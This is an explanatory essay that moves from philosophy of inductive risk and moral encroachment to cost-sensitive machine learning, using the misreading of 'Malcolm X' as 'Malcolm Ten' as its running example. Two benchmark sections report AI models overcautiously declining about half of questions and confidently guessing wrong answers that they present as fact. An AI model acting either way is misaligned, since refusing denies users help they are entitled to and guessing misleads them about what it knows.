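The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to people who know the costs. Rudner had anticipated this objection, replying that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the hypothesis has that probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These scientists have to put their findings in a form policymakers can use, and Steele argues that this itself requires value judgments.

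Jeffrey's division of labor suits some predictive systems. A program that flags possible matches for a trained reviewer can report a probability for each one, but the reviewer still has to make the final decision. A navigation system has to choose a street name without a reviewer, because reading out a 99.9% probability that the street is called "Malcolm Ten" wouldn't be practical for a driver.

### Can moral stakes make a belief unjustified?

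The argument from inductive risk concerns what scientists should accept, but some philosophers apply a similar argument to everyday beliefs about other people. *Moral Encroachment* (Moss 2018) describes moral encroachment as the view that the "epistemic status" of an opinion, which includes whether it is justified, can depend on its moral features. So two beliefs could have equally strong evidence, but only one might be justified because the other could wrong somebody.

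The Franklin case is the standard example. The philosopher Tamar Gendler drew attention to it in 2011, arguing that the woman's assumption may have fitted the evidence, because nearly all the Black men at the club were attendants. Gendler concluded that moral and rational requirements can conflict. Defenders of moral encroachment deny this conflict because they think the belief was not justified.

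Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019), gives a similar case with numbers. A club has 500 guests, of whom 5 are Black, and 50 staff, all of whom are Black. Everyone wears formal dress, so guests and staff can't be told apart by their clothing. A member called Agnes sees a Black man and concludes that he works there. The probability that she is right is 50/55, or about 91%. Most people would think a 90% chance of rain justifies believing that it will rain. Basu argues that Agnes's belief needs stronger support because, unlike a belief about the weather, it risks wronging a person.

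Basu supports this with a case about ordinary stakes. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish has no nuts, a diner who merely dislikes nuts can reasonably believe it, but one with a deadly allergy should not, even though both have the same evidence.

Bolinger gives a more exact test. The evidence is good enough to take a belief for granted only if the best action given the evidence would also be best if the belief were certain. Suppose Agnes would gain 1 unit of convenience by giving a member of staff her ticket straight away, but would do a guest C units of harm by giving it to him. With ten Black staff for every Black guest, handing over the ticket is the better choice only if C is less than 10. If Agnes were certain that the man worked there, it would be the better choice whatever C was. So when C is more than 10, she shouldn't take it for granted that he does. Bolinger thinks C is large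 in such cases because each mistake, though fairly minor by itself, adds to a pattern.

An error does much less harm if somebody is sure to notice it in time. If staff wear nameplates that Agnes can read as she approaches, the test shows that the same guess is harmless. She can assume the man works there and walk over to him, because she will discover a mistake before she speaks.

*Evidentialism* is the opposing view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Gardiner defends it by arguing that the woman at the Cosmos Club reasoned badly by ordinary standards. She ignored Franklin's clothes, how he was probably behaving as a host, and his age. At 80, he would have been very old for an attendant. She relied on race when better clues were available, much as a language model can rely on fame when the text contains the words that determine the answer.

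This reply fits the real event well, but Basu's example leaves those clues out. Gardiner's second reply covers such cases. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, we may believe that the dead bird was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow. Likewise, Agnes's evidence supports at most the belief that the man probably works there. On this view, her mistake is believing more than her evidence supports, and we don't need a moral rule to explain it.

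Gardiner also argues that moral encroachment has strange consequences. Suppose you have good evidence from a man's clothes and behavior that he belongs to a gang, and then learn that everyone in the gang is Asian, as he is. This could be further evidence that you are right. But your belief now rests partly on race, so on some versions of moral encroachment it needs more support than before. The new evidence could therefore make a justified belief unjustified.

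Gardiner also argues that the woman's failure was to overlook a relevant possibility, that Franklin was a member. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, replies that ignoring this possibility would have been racist even if Franklin had been an attendant. She concludes that moral considerations help determine which possibilities are relevant.

Other critics accept that the woman's belief may have been justified but think she acted wrongly. Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024), in *Morality Does Not Encroach*, argue that the history of racism raises the stakes of her behavior, so she should not have demanded her coat from a man without a uniform, even if her belief was reasonable. They imagine a similar club where nearly everyone present from a certain marginalized group is on the staff. A union organizer from that group sees a man from the same group, assumes he is an employee, and introduces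 herself, but he is a club member and an eminent scholar. She makes the same inference from the same statistics as the woman did, but it is far from clear that she wrongs him. This suggests that much of the wrong in Franklin's case came from the demand.

Basu replies that a belief can insult someone even if it never leads to action. A man who believes that women are bad drivers, but promises never to treat them differently, has still said something insulting. The example is persuasive about insult, but it doesn't show that moral stakes change how much evidence a belief needs, because an insulting belief may also be unjustified for ordinary reasons.

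Goodsell and Hawthorne also argue that if morality significantly affected belief, it would have to affect *credences*, the probabilities that a person gives to claims. With Basu's numbers, this would make Agnes's credences conflict with what she knows. Suppose that, out of respect, she lowered her credence that each Black person in the club was on the staff from 91% to 80%. There are 55 Black people in the club, so her credences would imply an expected 44 staff among them, but she knows that there are 50. On Basu's own account, the moral stakes raise the level of support a belief needs, so Agnes could keep her credence at 91%.

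This is a strong reason for a predictive system to keep its probability estimates accurate and to take the costs into account when deciding how to act on them. An evidentialist and a defender of a higher threshold could both design the system that way, and both would make it wait for a uniform before handing over a ticket.

They could still disagree about a stored label that nobody has used, such as "staff" next to a guest's name in a database. If a belief can itself wrong someone, perhaps such a record can too, whereas on Goodsell and Hawthorne's view the main concern would be what people do with it. The 6,332 unsent alerts in TransUnion's files are a similar case, but they don't test the theory well, because a shared name is such weak evidence of terrorism that an evidentialist would object to them too.

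## What changes when unequal costs are applied at the moment of decision?

A developer can leave a trained model unchanged and apply error costs only when a program chooses its answer. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends this approach for two standard learning methods of the time. The developer trains the model on unadjusted data, and the program uses the model's probability for each possible answer to choose the one with the lowest expected cost. Sometimes that isn't the most probable answer. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

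With only two readings of X, the calculation is short. Let p be the probability that the X is a surname, c₁ the cost of saying the letter when the X is a numeral, and c₂ the cost of saying "ten" when the X is a surname. If correct readings cost nothing, the expected costs are

say the letter: (1 − p) × c₁

say "ten": p × c₂

The letter has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)c₁ < pc₂, which rearranges to

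p > c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for reading the X as a letter is 50%, and the program does best by giving the more probable reading. In the invented example of 10,000 strings, a misread surname did 500 times as much harm as a misread numeral. That lowers the threshold to 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the program should read the X as a letter even when there is a 99.7% chance that it is a numeral.

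### How strong a clue has to be

Ten of the 10,000 strings were surnames, so p is 0.1% for a string without any context. That is below the threshold, so "ten" is still the better answer. Reading every X as a numeral costs 5,000 units, compared with 9,990 for reading every X as a letter.

Weak evidence can reverse this. The odds of a surname are 1 to 999, and the threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 500, so a clue is strong enough if it is about twice as common near surnames as near numerals. A program designed for accuracy would need a clue 999 times as common.

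Suppose a word such as "Boulevard" follows X in six of the ten cases where X is a surname, but in only one in ten of the cases where it is a numeral. An X before such a word has a 0.6% chance of being a surname, so the program should say the letter there and "ten" everywhere else.

| Invented example, 10,000 strings | Always say "ten" | Say the letter before "Boulevard" |
|---|---|---|
| Surnames misread (of 10) | 10 | 4 |
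| Numerals misread (of 9,990) | 0 | 999 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| Total cost | 5,000 | 2,999 |

The clue reduces the harm by 40% but makes mistakes about 100 times as common, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would think the program had broken. The clue is worth using only if a misread surname is at least about 167 times as bad as a misread numeral. A better clue would avoid most of this trade-off, as did the rule that found all ten surnames and misread only 100 numerals.

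The same model can serve settings with different costs, because only the threshold has to change. Elkan illustrates this with card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. The bank earns 2% of each legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. With these figures, it should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%. A speech program could likewise use a lower threshold for "intravenous" in a clinical instruction than in a film review.

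Base rates differ between settings too. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a model's probabilities when it moves to a setting with a different base rate. It is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

For example, if half of the Xs in an archive about the Nation of Islam are surnames, the base-rate odds there are 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 999. If the model gives a string a 0.05% chance of being a surname, correcting for the archive's odds raises that chance to about 33%. The correction assumes that surnames and numerals each appear in the same kinds of sentences in the archive as they do elsewhere.

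### Asking instead of answering

A program that can ask a question or pass the case to a person can abstain instead of choosing an answer. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for when to abstain. As formulated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the rule is to abstain when the expected cost of the best answer is higher than the cost of abstaining.

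Suppose asking costs 0.2 units, a fifth as much as misreading a numeral. If p is the probability of a surname, saying "ten" has an expected cost of 500p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is above 0.04%. Saying the letter has an expected cost of 1 − p, which exceeds 0.2 when p is below 80%. Asking is therefore the best choice when p is between 0.04% and 80%.

| Probability of a surname | Cost of saying "ten" | Cost of saying the letter | Cost of asking | Best choice |
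|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Say "ten" |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 10% | 50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 90% | 450 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Say the letter |

The base rate of 0.1% is inside this range, so a program with no clues should ask about every string. That would reduce the total cost from 5,000 units to 2,000, but the program would ask 10,000 questions to protect ten surnames. Drivers would turn the voice off long before then, so the cost of a question must rise above 0.2 as the program asks more of them.

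A map company can have an employee check a street's name once, and the answer will serve every driver who takes that street afterwards. The check might cost far more than 0.2 units in total, but much less than 0.2 units per spoken direction. In other products, abstaining just means saying less. A search engine could have left the criminal convictions out of its summary about Ashley MacIsaac, and few readers would have missed them.

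Chow's rule also assumes that abstaining has a fixed cost, which is true only if the person who takes over always gets the answer right. Suppose a reviewer reads all numerals correctly but fails to correct "ten" for one surname in 100. Asking then costs 0.2 + 5p, and the upper end of the range where asking is best falls from 80% to about 13%. If the reviewer misses half of the surnames, that range shrinks to between 0.08% and 0.32%. Above 0.32%, saying the letter without asking does less harm. Reviewers who see hundreds of numerals for every surname could easily get into the habit of approving "ten", and they would then give little protection against misread surnames.

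### Getting very small probabilities right

Several of these decisions depend on distinguishing probabilities of 0.04%, 0.1% and 0.2%. If a model gives a surname a probability of 0.03% when the true figure is 0.3%, the program will say "ten" at an expected cost of 1.5 units, although asking would have cost 0.2 units.

An ordinary calibration check could easily miss this error. Researchers often sort a model's predictions into groups, such as those between 0% and 10%, and compare each group's average prediction with how often the event happened. An error of 0.27 percentage points hardly shows on that scale, even though the model's figure is ten times too low.

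A finer check takes a lot of labelled data. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 strings to which the model gave a 0.2% chance of being a surname. If that figure is right, the expected number of surnames is 20, but by chance the count could easily be anywhere from 11 to 29. A sample of that size therefore can't reliably distinguish a true rate of 0.2% from one of 0.3%.

The usual argument that training produces calibrated models is also weaker here. Kalai and colleagues apply it to models that have completed only their first stage of training, and note that later stages can make calibration worse. They reproduce OpenAI's 2023 plots of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good outputs, and less so afterwards. Each question had four options, so the plots are little evidence of how well calibrated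 the model is for events with a probability of one in 1,000.

Developers can partly work around poor calibration. Naive Bayes classifiers are simple models whose probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but they tend to rank cases in the right order. Elkan advises developers to find the cutoff for such a model by experiment instead of using the theoretical threshold. For instance, they could try several cutoffs on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

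*Multiple Reject Thresholds* similarly proposes a separate abstention threshold for each class, because Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It reports that this worked better for classifying remote-sensing images. A speech developer could likewise choose one cutoff for "ten" and another for the letter.

Both methods need labelled examples of the rare case. With only ten surnames, one unusual sentence could move the best cutoff a long way. No cutoff will help if the model ranks surnames no higher than numerals.

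### Tests that reward guessing

A chatbot can decline to answer in its own words, but it has to learn when to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage language models from declining. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct scores p points on average, so even a poor guess scores better than admitting ignorance.

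An honest model can therefore score lower than a worse one. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher because some of its guesses are right. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit. As long as developers try to do well on such tests, they will tend to favour models that guess.

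Their proposal is to state a confidence target in the instructions of existing tests. If the target is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) A model should answer when its chance of being right is above the target and abstain when it is below.

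Stating the target lets one model do well at every level of strictness. If a test hides its penalty, a cautious model will do well under a harsh penalty and badly under a mild one, and no model will be best at both unless it is always right. Stating the target also lets researchers check whether a model adjusts to it. They can ask the same questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, and see whether the model's errors become rarer as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this ability to adjust *behavioral calibration*, and say that existing models may or may not have it.

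The penalty works like the cost threshold, but a single target sets the same penalty for every wrong answer. In the invented example, where asking costs 0.2 units, the program should say the letter only if it is at least 80% likely to be right, which corresponds to a penalty of 4. It should say "ten" only if that is at least 99.96% likely to be right, which corresponds to a penalty of 2,499.

A test with a 90% target, or even a 99% target, would not help with the surnames, because a model that gives "ten" a probability of 99.9% every time would still answer "ten" every time. The proposal discourages a model from guessing when it is unsure, but a model can often be justifiably confident in the usual answer.

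Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They also note that some mistakes depend on context missing from the question, as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones.

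### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. The researchers told each model that it should answer only if it was confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer.

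They also measure guessing with a *hallucination rate*, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly in 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions, more than it got right, even though it had been told to answer only when confident.

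Some newer models guess much less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But guessing hasn't declined steadily. In November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, it was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The October and November figures come from version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from 2025 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

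The published figures are detailed enough to show how the best model depends on the penalty. In the following table, the percentages of wrong answers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy and the scores with a penalty of 9 are approximate because they were calculated from the company's rounded figures.

| Model, October 2026 | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
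| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | about 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | about 30 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude Opus 5.5 is the best of the three models. Gemini 4 Carbon is best under the penalty that Artificial Analysis uses, and Gemini 4 Argon overtakes it once the penalty exceeds about four times the reward for a right answer. A hospital and a quiz website could reasonably choose different models from the same results. However, the comparison assumes the models would give the same answers under every penalty. A model with good behavioral calibration would answer fewer questions if told that each mistake loses nine points.

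Artificial Analysis also now penalizes wrong guesses in its main ranking, the kind of change that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in the ranking and avoiding hallucination another 5%. If a model gets 60% of questions right and guesses wrong on half of the rest, another guess raises its score only if it is at least about 77% likely to be right. But this threshold changes with the model's results, so it isn't the fixed, stated threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

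These rates measure whether models abstain when they don't know a fact. They don't show whether a model can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, or whether its mistakes fall mainly on less famous people, so a model with a very low hallucination rate could still say "Malcolm Ten".

### When declining does more harm than guessing

Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model decline to answer too often. On AA-Omniscience, a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in 2025. Jackson and colleagues note that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The best scores are now far above zero, so refusing everything would no longer put a model near the top.

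In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave answers that matched the reference descriptions in 38.8% of cases. Llama declined far more of the other questions, so it gave false answers in only 30% of cases, compared with 59% for Gemma. Here abstention prevented errors without reducing the number of good answers. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions, and gpt-oss-20b declined 56%. The paper argues that declining this often severely limits a model's usefulness, and recommends that models tell users where to find reliable information when they decline.

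A wrong guess may also do little harm if somebody can easily check it. A programmer who tests an AI-written fix may find out within minutes that it doesn't work, and would often prefer an attempt with a 30% chance of success to "I don't know". A high penalty for wrong answers would discourage such attempts. Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence targets to programming benchmarks too, but their proposal would allow a lower target there than for medical facts.

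### Unknown costs and missing contexts

The threshold depends on accurate cost estimates. If a misread surname is 50 times as bad as a misread numeral, the threshold is about 2%. If it is 5,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.02%. Once the cost ratio exceeds 999, the threshold falls below the base rate, and a program that couldn't ask would read every X as a letter unless it had evidence against a surname. It would turn Pope Pius X into "Pius Ex". Setting a very high cost as a precaution can therefore produce thousands of mistakes.

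Costs can also vary from one case to the next, as they did with the card payments. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, summarises work with Zadrozny on problems where neither the costs nor the probabilities are known for new cases, so a developer has to estimate both. A bank can at least see the amount of a payment before approving it. A navigation app has no such figure for how much a listener will mind a misread name, so people have to supply the costs another way.

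Even exact costs can't help a program recognise a context that its model doesn't represent. Suppose a model gives every X a 0.1% chance of being a surname, whatever words surround it. Changing the costs can make the program read all 10,000 as the letter instead of "ten", or ask about all of them, but it can't make the program treat the ten surnames differently from the numerals. The lowest total cost is then 2,000 units, from asking every time, compared with 100 for the rule that looked for signs of a surname.

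If the model gives the surname reading a probability of zero, the expected cost of saying "ten" is zero no matter how high the cost of misreading a surname is, so the program will say "ten" without asking. A table of costs has a similar gap when developers overlook a reading. For example, they can't set a cost for misreading "IV" as "four" in a medical product unless they realise that it can mean "intravenous".

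## Can the training loss itself protect rare contexts?

If a model can't tell surnames from numerals, a developer has to change what it learns, for example by changing the training loss. An *asymmetric loss* penalises some kinds of mistake more than others, so a rare, harmful mistake can influence training as much as a common one.

The simplest design is cost-weighted cross-entropy, which multiplies the loss on each example by the cost of getting that example wrong:

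loss = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of training examples, wᵢ is the cost for example i, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

In the invented example of 10,000 strings, learning to recognise every surname could lower the ordinary loss by at most 0.008 nats per string. If each surname has a weight of 500, a model that ignores the surrounding words can't get its loss below about 0.95 nats. Learning to recognise surnames could then lower the loss by about 120 times as much, which could determine whether a small model learns to do it at all.

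The weights also change the probabilities that the model reports. If the true probability of a surname is q and surnames have a weight of w, the model minimises its loss by reporting

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

For a string without any clues, the weighted model outputs 33% when the true probability q is 0.1%. Its output passes 50% exactly when q passes 1/501, which is the threshold an unweighted model would need for the same difference in harm between the two errors. So with unlimited data and capacity, weighting the loss and moving the threshold produce the same decisions. If a developer did both, the difference in harm would be counted twice, and the program would treat a misread surname as 250,000 times as bad as a misread numeral.

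### Rare labels and rare contexts

Many methods for rare cases put weights on labels, the answers a model can give. In the invented example, every string is a name followed by X, so the rare label (the letter) always goes with the rare context (a surname), but this isn't true of ordinary text. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 Xs, 60,000 of them letters and 40,000 numerals. Nearly all the letters come from phrases such as "X-ray" and "Generation X", and only 10 are surnames. The letter is now the more common label, so a method that favours rare labels would favour the numeral and make "Malcolm Ten" more likely.

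Giving every letter a weight of 500 wouldn't solve the problem either. Surnames would still account for only one in 6,000 of the letters, and the model would favour the letter whenever it was unsure, so it would misread the names of more popes and kings. To protect the surnames, the developer has to give the extra weight to those ten examples, which somebody has to mark first.

### Weighting by difficulty or frequency

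Focal loss needs no such marks. Researchers developed it for finding objects in images, where easy background regions far outnumber the objects. As *SIDE* (2025) explains, it reduces the influence of examples that the model already gets right. If p is the probability of the correct answer, the loss on an example is

(1 − p)^γ × (−ln p)

The developer chooses γ, and a value of 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. When γ is 2, a numeral that the model reads with 99.9% confidence keeps a millionth of its ordinary loss, while a surname that the model gives a probability of 0.1% keeps 99.8%.

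Focal loss doesn't require the developer to know how common each context is, how harmful each mistake is or which group each example belongs to, but it treats a harmful mistake the same as a harmless one that is equally hard to avoid. It also emphasises mislabelled examples, because a model that has learned the right reading will give a wrong label a very low probability. It distorts probabilities too. With γ at 2, a model that ignored context would minimise its loss by giving every string about a 7% chance of being a surname, when the true chance is 0.1%. A program that compared that 7% with a threshold of 0.2% would read every X as a letter.

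Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, adapted the idea to tasks where several labels can apply at once. A photograph may contain a dog and a bicycle but none of hundreds of other objects that a model can name, so absent labels dominate training. Their loss, which they call simply asymmetric loss or ASL, has one formula for labels that are present and another for labels that are absent. *An Asymmetric Contrastive Loss for Handling Imbalanced Datasets* (2022) sets them out:

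present: (1 − p)^γ₊ × (−ln p)

absent: r^γ₋ × (−ln(1 − r)), where r = max(p − m, 0)

In these formulas, p is the predicted probability that the label is present, and m is a margin. An absent label adds no loss when p is below m. The developer normally makes γ₋ larger than γ₊.

Suppose a speech program tags each word with labels such as "surname" and "date", with γ₊ at 0, γ₋ at 4 and m at 0.05. If the model gives "surname" a probability of 30% for a word that is a surname, the loss is 1.20 nats, the same as in cross-entropy. If the word isn't a surname, the loss is only 0.001 nats, compared with 0.36 in cross-entropy, and at a probability of 4% it would be zero. The developer has to know that labels are present less often than absent, but not by how much. The formula is the same for every surname, so it gives no extra weight to a rare one like X over a common one like Smith.

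Logit adjustment, a method that Menon and colleagues proposed, uses the frequency of each label directly. A network first computes a score f for each label, known as a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives the training version, in which the frequency π of each label in the training data enters the calculation:

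loss = −ln [ π_y^τ e^(f_y) / Σₖ π_k^τ e^(f_k) ]

Here y is the correct label, the sum runs over all labels, and τ sets the strength of the adjustment. During training, the formula adds the advantage that common labels get from their frequency, so the model doesn't have to build it into the scores. Using the scores later without the frequencies removes that advantage. A developer can get a similar result by training an ordinary model and then subtracting τ ln π from its scores.

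For example, an X before "Boulevard" had a 0.6% chance of being a surname. Numerals are 999 times as common as surnames, so with τ at 1 the adjustment multiplies the odds of a surname by 999, which raises the chance to about 86%. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that the aim is to minimise the balanced error, which gives every label equal importance however often it occurs. Here, that means treating a misread surname as 999 times as bad as a misread numeral. A developer who thought the right ratio was 500 could set τ to 0.9.

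A class's rarity is a poor measure of how harmful its errors are. The snake project had 6,472 images of its most common species and 5 of its rarest. Adjusting the loss for frequency strongly favours the rarest species whether or not it is venomous, even though missing a venomous snake is the worse mistake.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the method also assumes the mix of examples within each label is the same in training and in use. A developer who trains on letters from "X-ray" and then uses the model on street names breaks that assumption.

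### Protecting the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, can target a rare context within a common label. The developer divides the training examples into groups, and training minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

loss = max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

A model that gives every X a 99.9% chance of being a numeral has about the same average loss as one that gives the correct answer a probability of 99.2% on every string. With surnames as a separate group, the group DRO loss is 6.9 for the first model and 0.008 for the second.

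*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a practical way to do this. The procedure gives each group a weight, raises that weight when the group's loss is high, and multiplies the group's updates to the model by it. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 6.9 and 0.001, one step at a typical setting might raise the first group's weight to two-thirds. The developer needs to know the group of every training example, but the finished model can make predictions on new examples without that information.

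| Loss | What gets more influence | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted cross-entropy | Examples with costly errors | The cost of an error on each example |
| Focal loss | Examples that the model finds hard | No frequencies, costs or groups |
| ASL | Labels that are present | That present labels are the scarce ones |
| Logit adjustment | Rare labels | The frequency of each label |
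| Group DRO | The group with the highest loss | The group of each example |

A group can have the highest loss because it is harder to predict, even if errors do more harm in another group. A developer who knows these harms can multiply each group's loss by the harm its errors cause before taking the maximum.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset they built for the purpose. They placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land, so the background was usually a good clue. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The researchers divided the images into four groups by bird and background, and measured accuracy on the worst group as well as the average.

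They also varied the *regularization*, the methods that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. One of these, an L2 penalty, adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, which discourages large parameters.

| Accuracy on new Waterbirds images | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, standard penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
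| Ordinary loss, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and extra priority for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

With the standard penalty, both models got every training image right, including all 56 waterbirds on land. A network can memorise 56 pictures without learning to ignore the background. Once it has memorised them, the loss is close to zero in every group, and group DRO has little left to correct. On a second dataset, of celebrity photographs, both models scored 41.1% on the worst group with the standard penalty, so group DRO didn't help.

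The strong penalty prevented memorisation, so the models could not fit every training example. The ordinary model fit the rare group poorly and got only 35.7% of its worst group right even in training, while group DRO kept that figure at 97.5%. Regularization therefore made the choice of loss matter, but without group DRO it made the rare group's results much worse.

A simpler method is to draw training examples equally often from each group. This reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, against 91.4% for group DRO. It didn't help on a language task that involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In that dataset, words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction, and the smallest group contained examples where they didn't. Equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached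 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting a loss can fade as training continues. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and weighted one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weights and its predictions.

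A short calculation shows why. When a network gets an example right by a wide margin, its loss on that example is approximately e^(−m), where m is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the wrong one. With a weight of w, the loss becomes

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. That is a large change when margins are around 3. But a network that gets every example right can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger, and if margins reach 100, a reduction of 5.5 has little effect.

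An L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect by keeping the scores small. Dropout, another common form of regularization, doesn't limit the scores and didn't help. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the penalty, because a weight's influence then depends on a setting unrelated to costs. A developer who enters a cost ratio of 500 can't assume that the trained model will reflect that ratio.

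Unlike weighting, discarding some examples of one animal had a lasting effect. This fits the experience of Sproat and Jaitly, who improved their text normalizer by dropping most of the unchanged tokens. But a developer with only ten surnames would have to discard nearly all of the numerals to balance the two.

Xu, Ye and Ruan later used margins to explain formally how the effect of importance weights fades, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that when training is limited, the benefit of weighting depends partly on how the weights affect those margins.

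This suggests setting the margins directly. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes a loss by Cao and colleagues that requires wider margins for rarer labels, with each margin inversely proportional to the fourth root of the label's frequency. A label that is 999 times as rare as another would get a margin about 5.6 times as wide. If the scores can grow without limit, the effect of a fixed margin fades, as that of a weight does, so this approach also needs a way to keep the scores small.

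Another option is to train the whole network normally and then retrain only its last layer on a small set in which every group is equally common. The last layer has relatively few parameters, so it is less able to memorise the examples, and the developer needs group labels only for the small set. This works only if the earlier layers already respond to the deciding clue, such as the shape of the bird or a mention of the Nation of Islam.

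The fading matters less for models that see each example only a few times. Byrd and Lipton's language model needed more than 100 passes through the training data before its answers settled under the most extreme weights, but developers usually train that model on a new task for three or four passes.

### Tests on language and speech

In air traffic control, a wrong altitude is far more dangerous than a wrong greeting. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 controllers how serious it is to miss or misunderstand each kind of information. They then trained an open language model, Qwen3-8B, to extract information from controllers' instructions, once with ordinary cross-entropy loss and once with extra weight on words for critical items such as altitudes, runways and call signs.

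| Qwen3-8B on 500 instructions | No extra training | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything needed recovered | 8.0% | 39.6% | 58.4% |
| Ordinary score, all items equal | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The improvement is large, but the comparison covers only one model. The ordinary score also rose, which is surprising if the loss weights only shifted training from minor items to critical ones. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did slightly better than the weighted loss without any extra training. Given a detailed prompt with rules and examples, it recovered everything in 61.4% of instructions.

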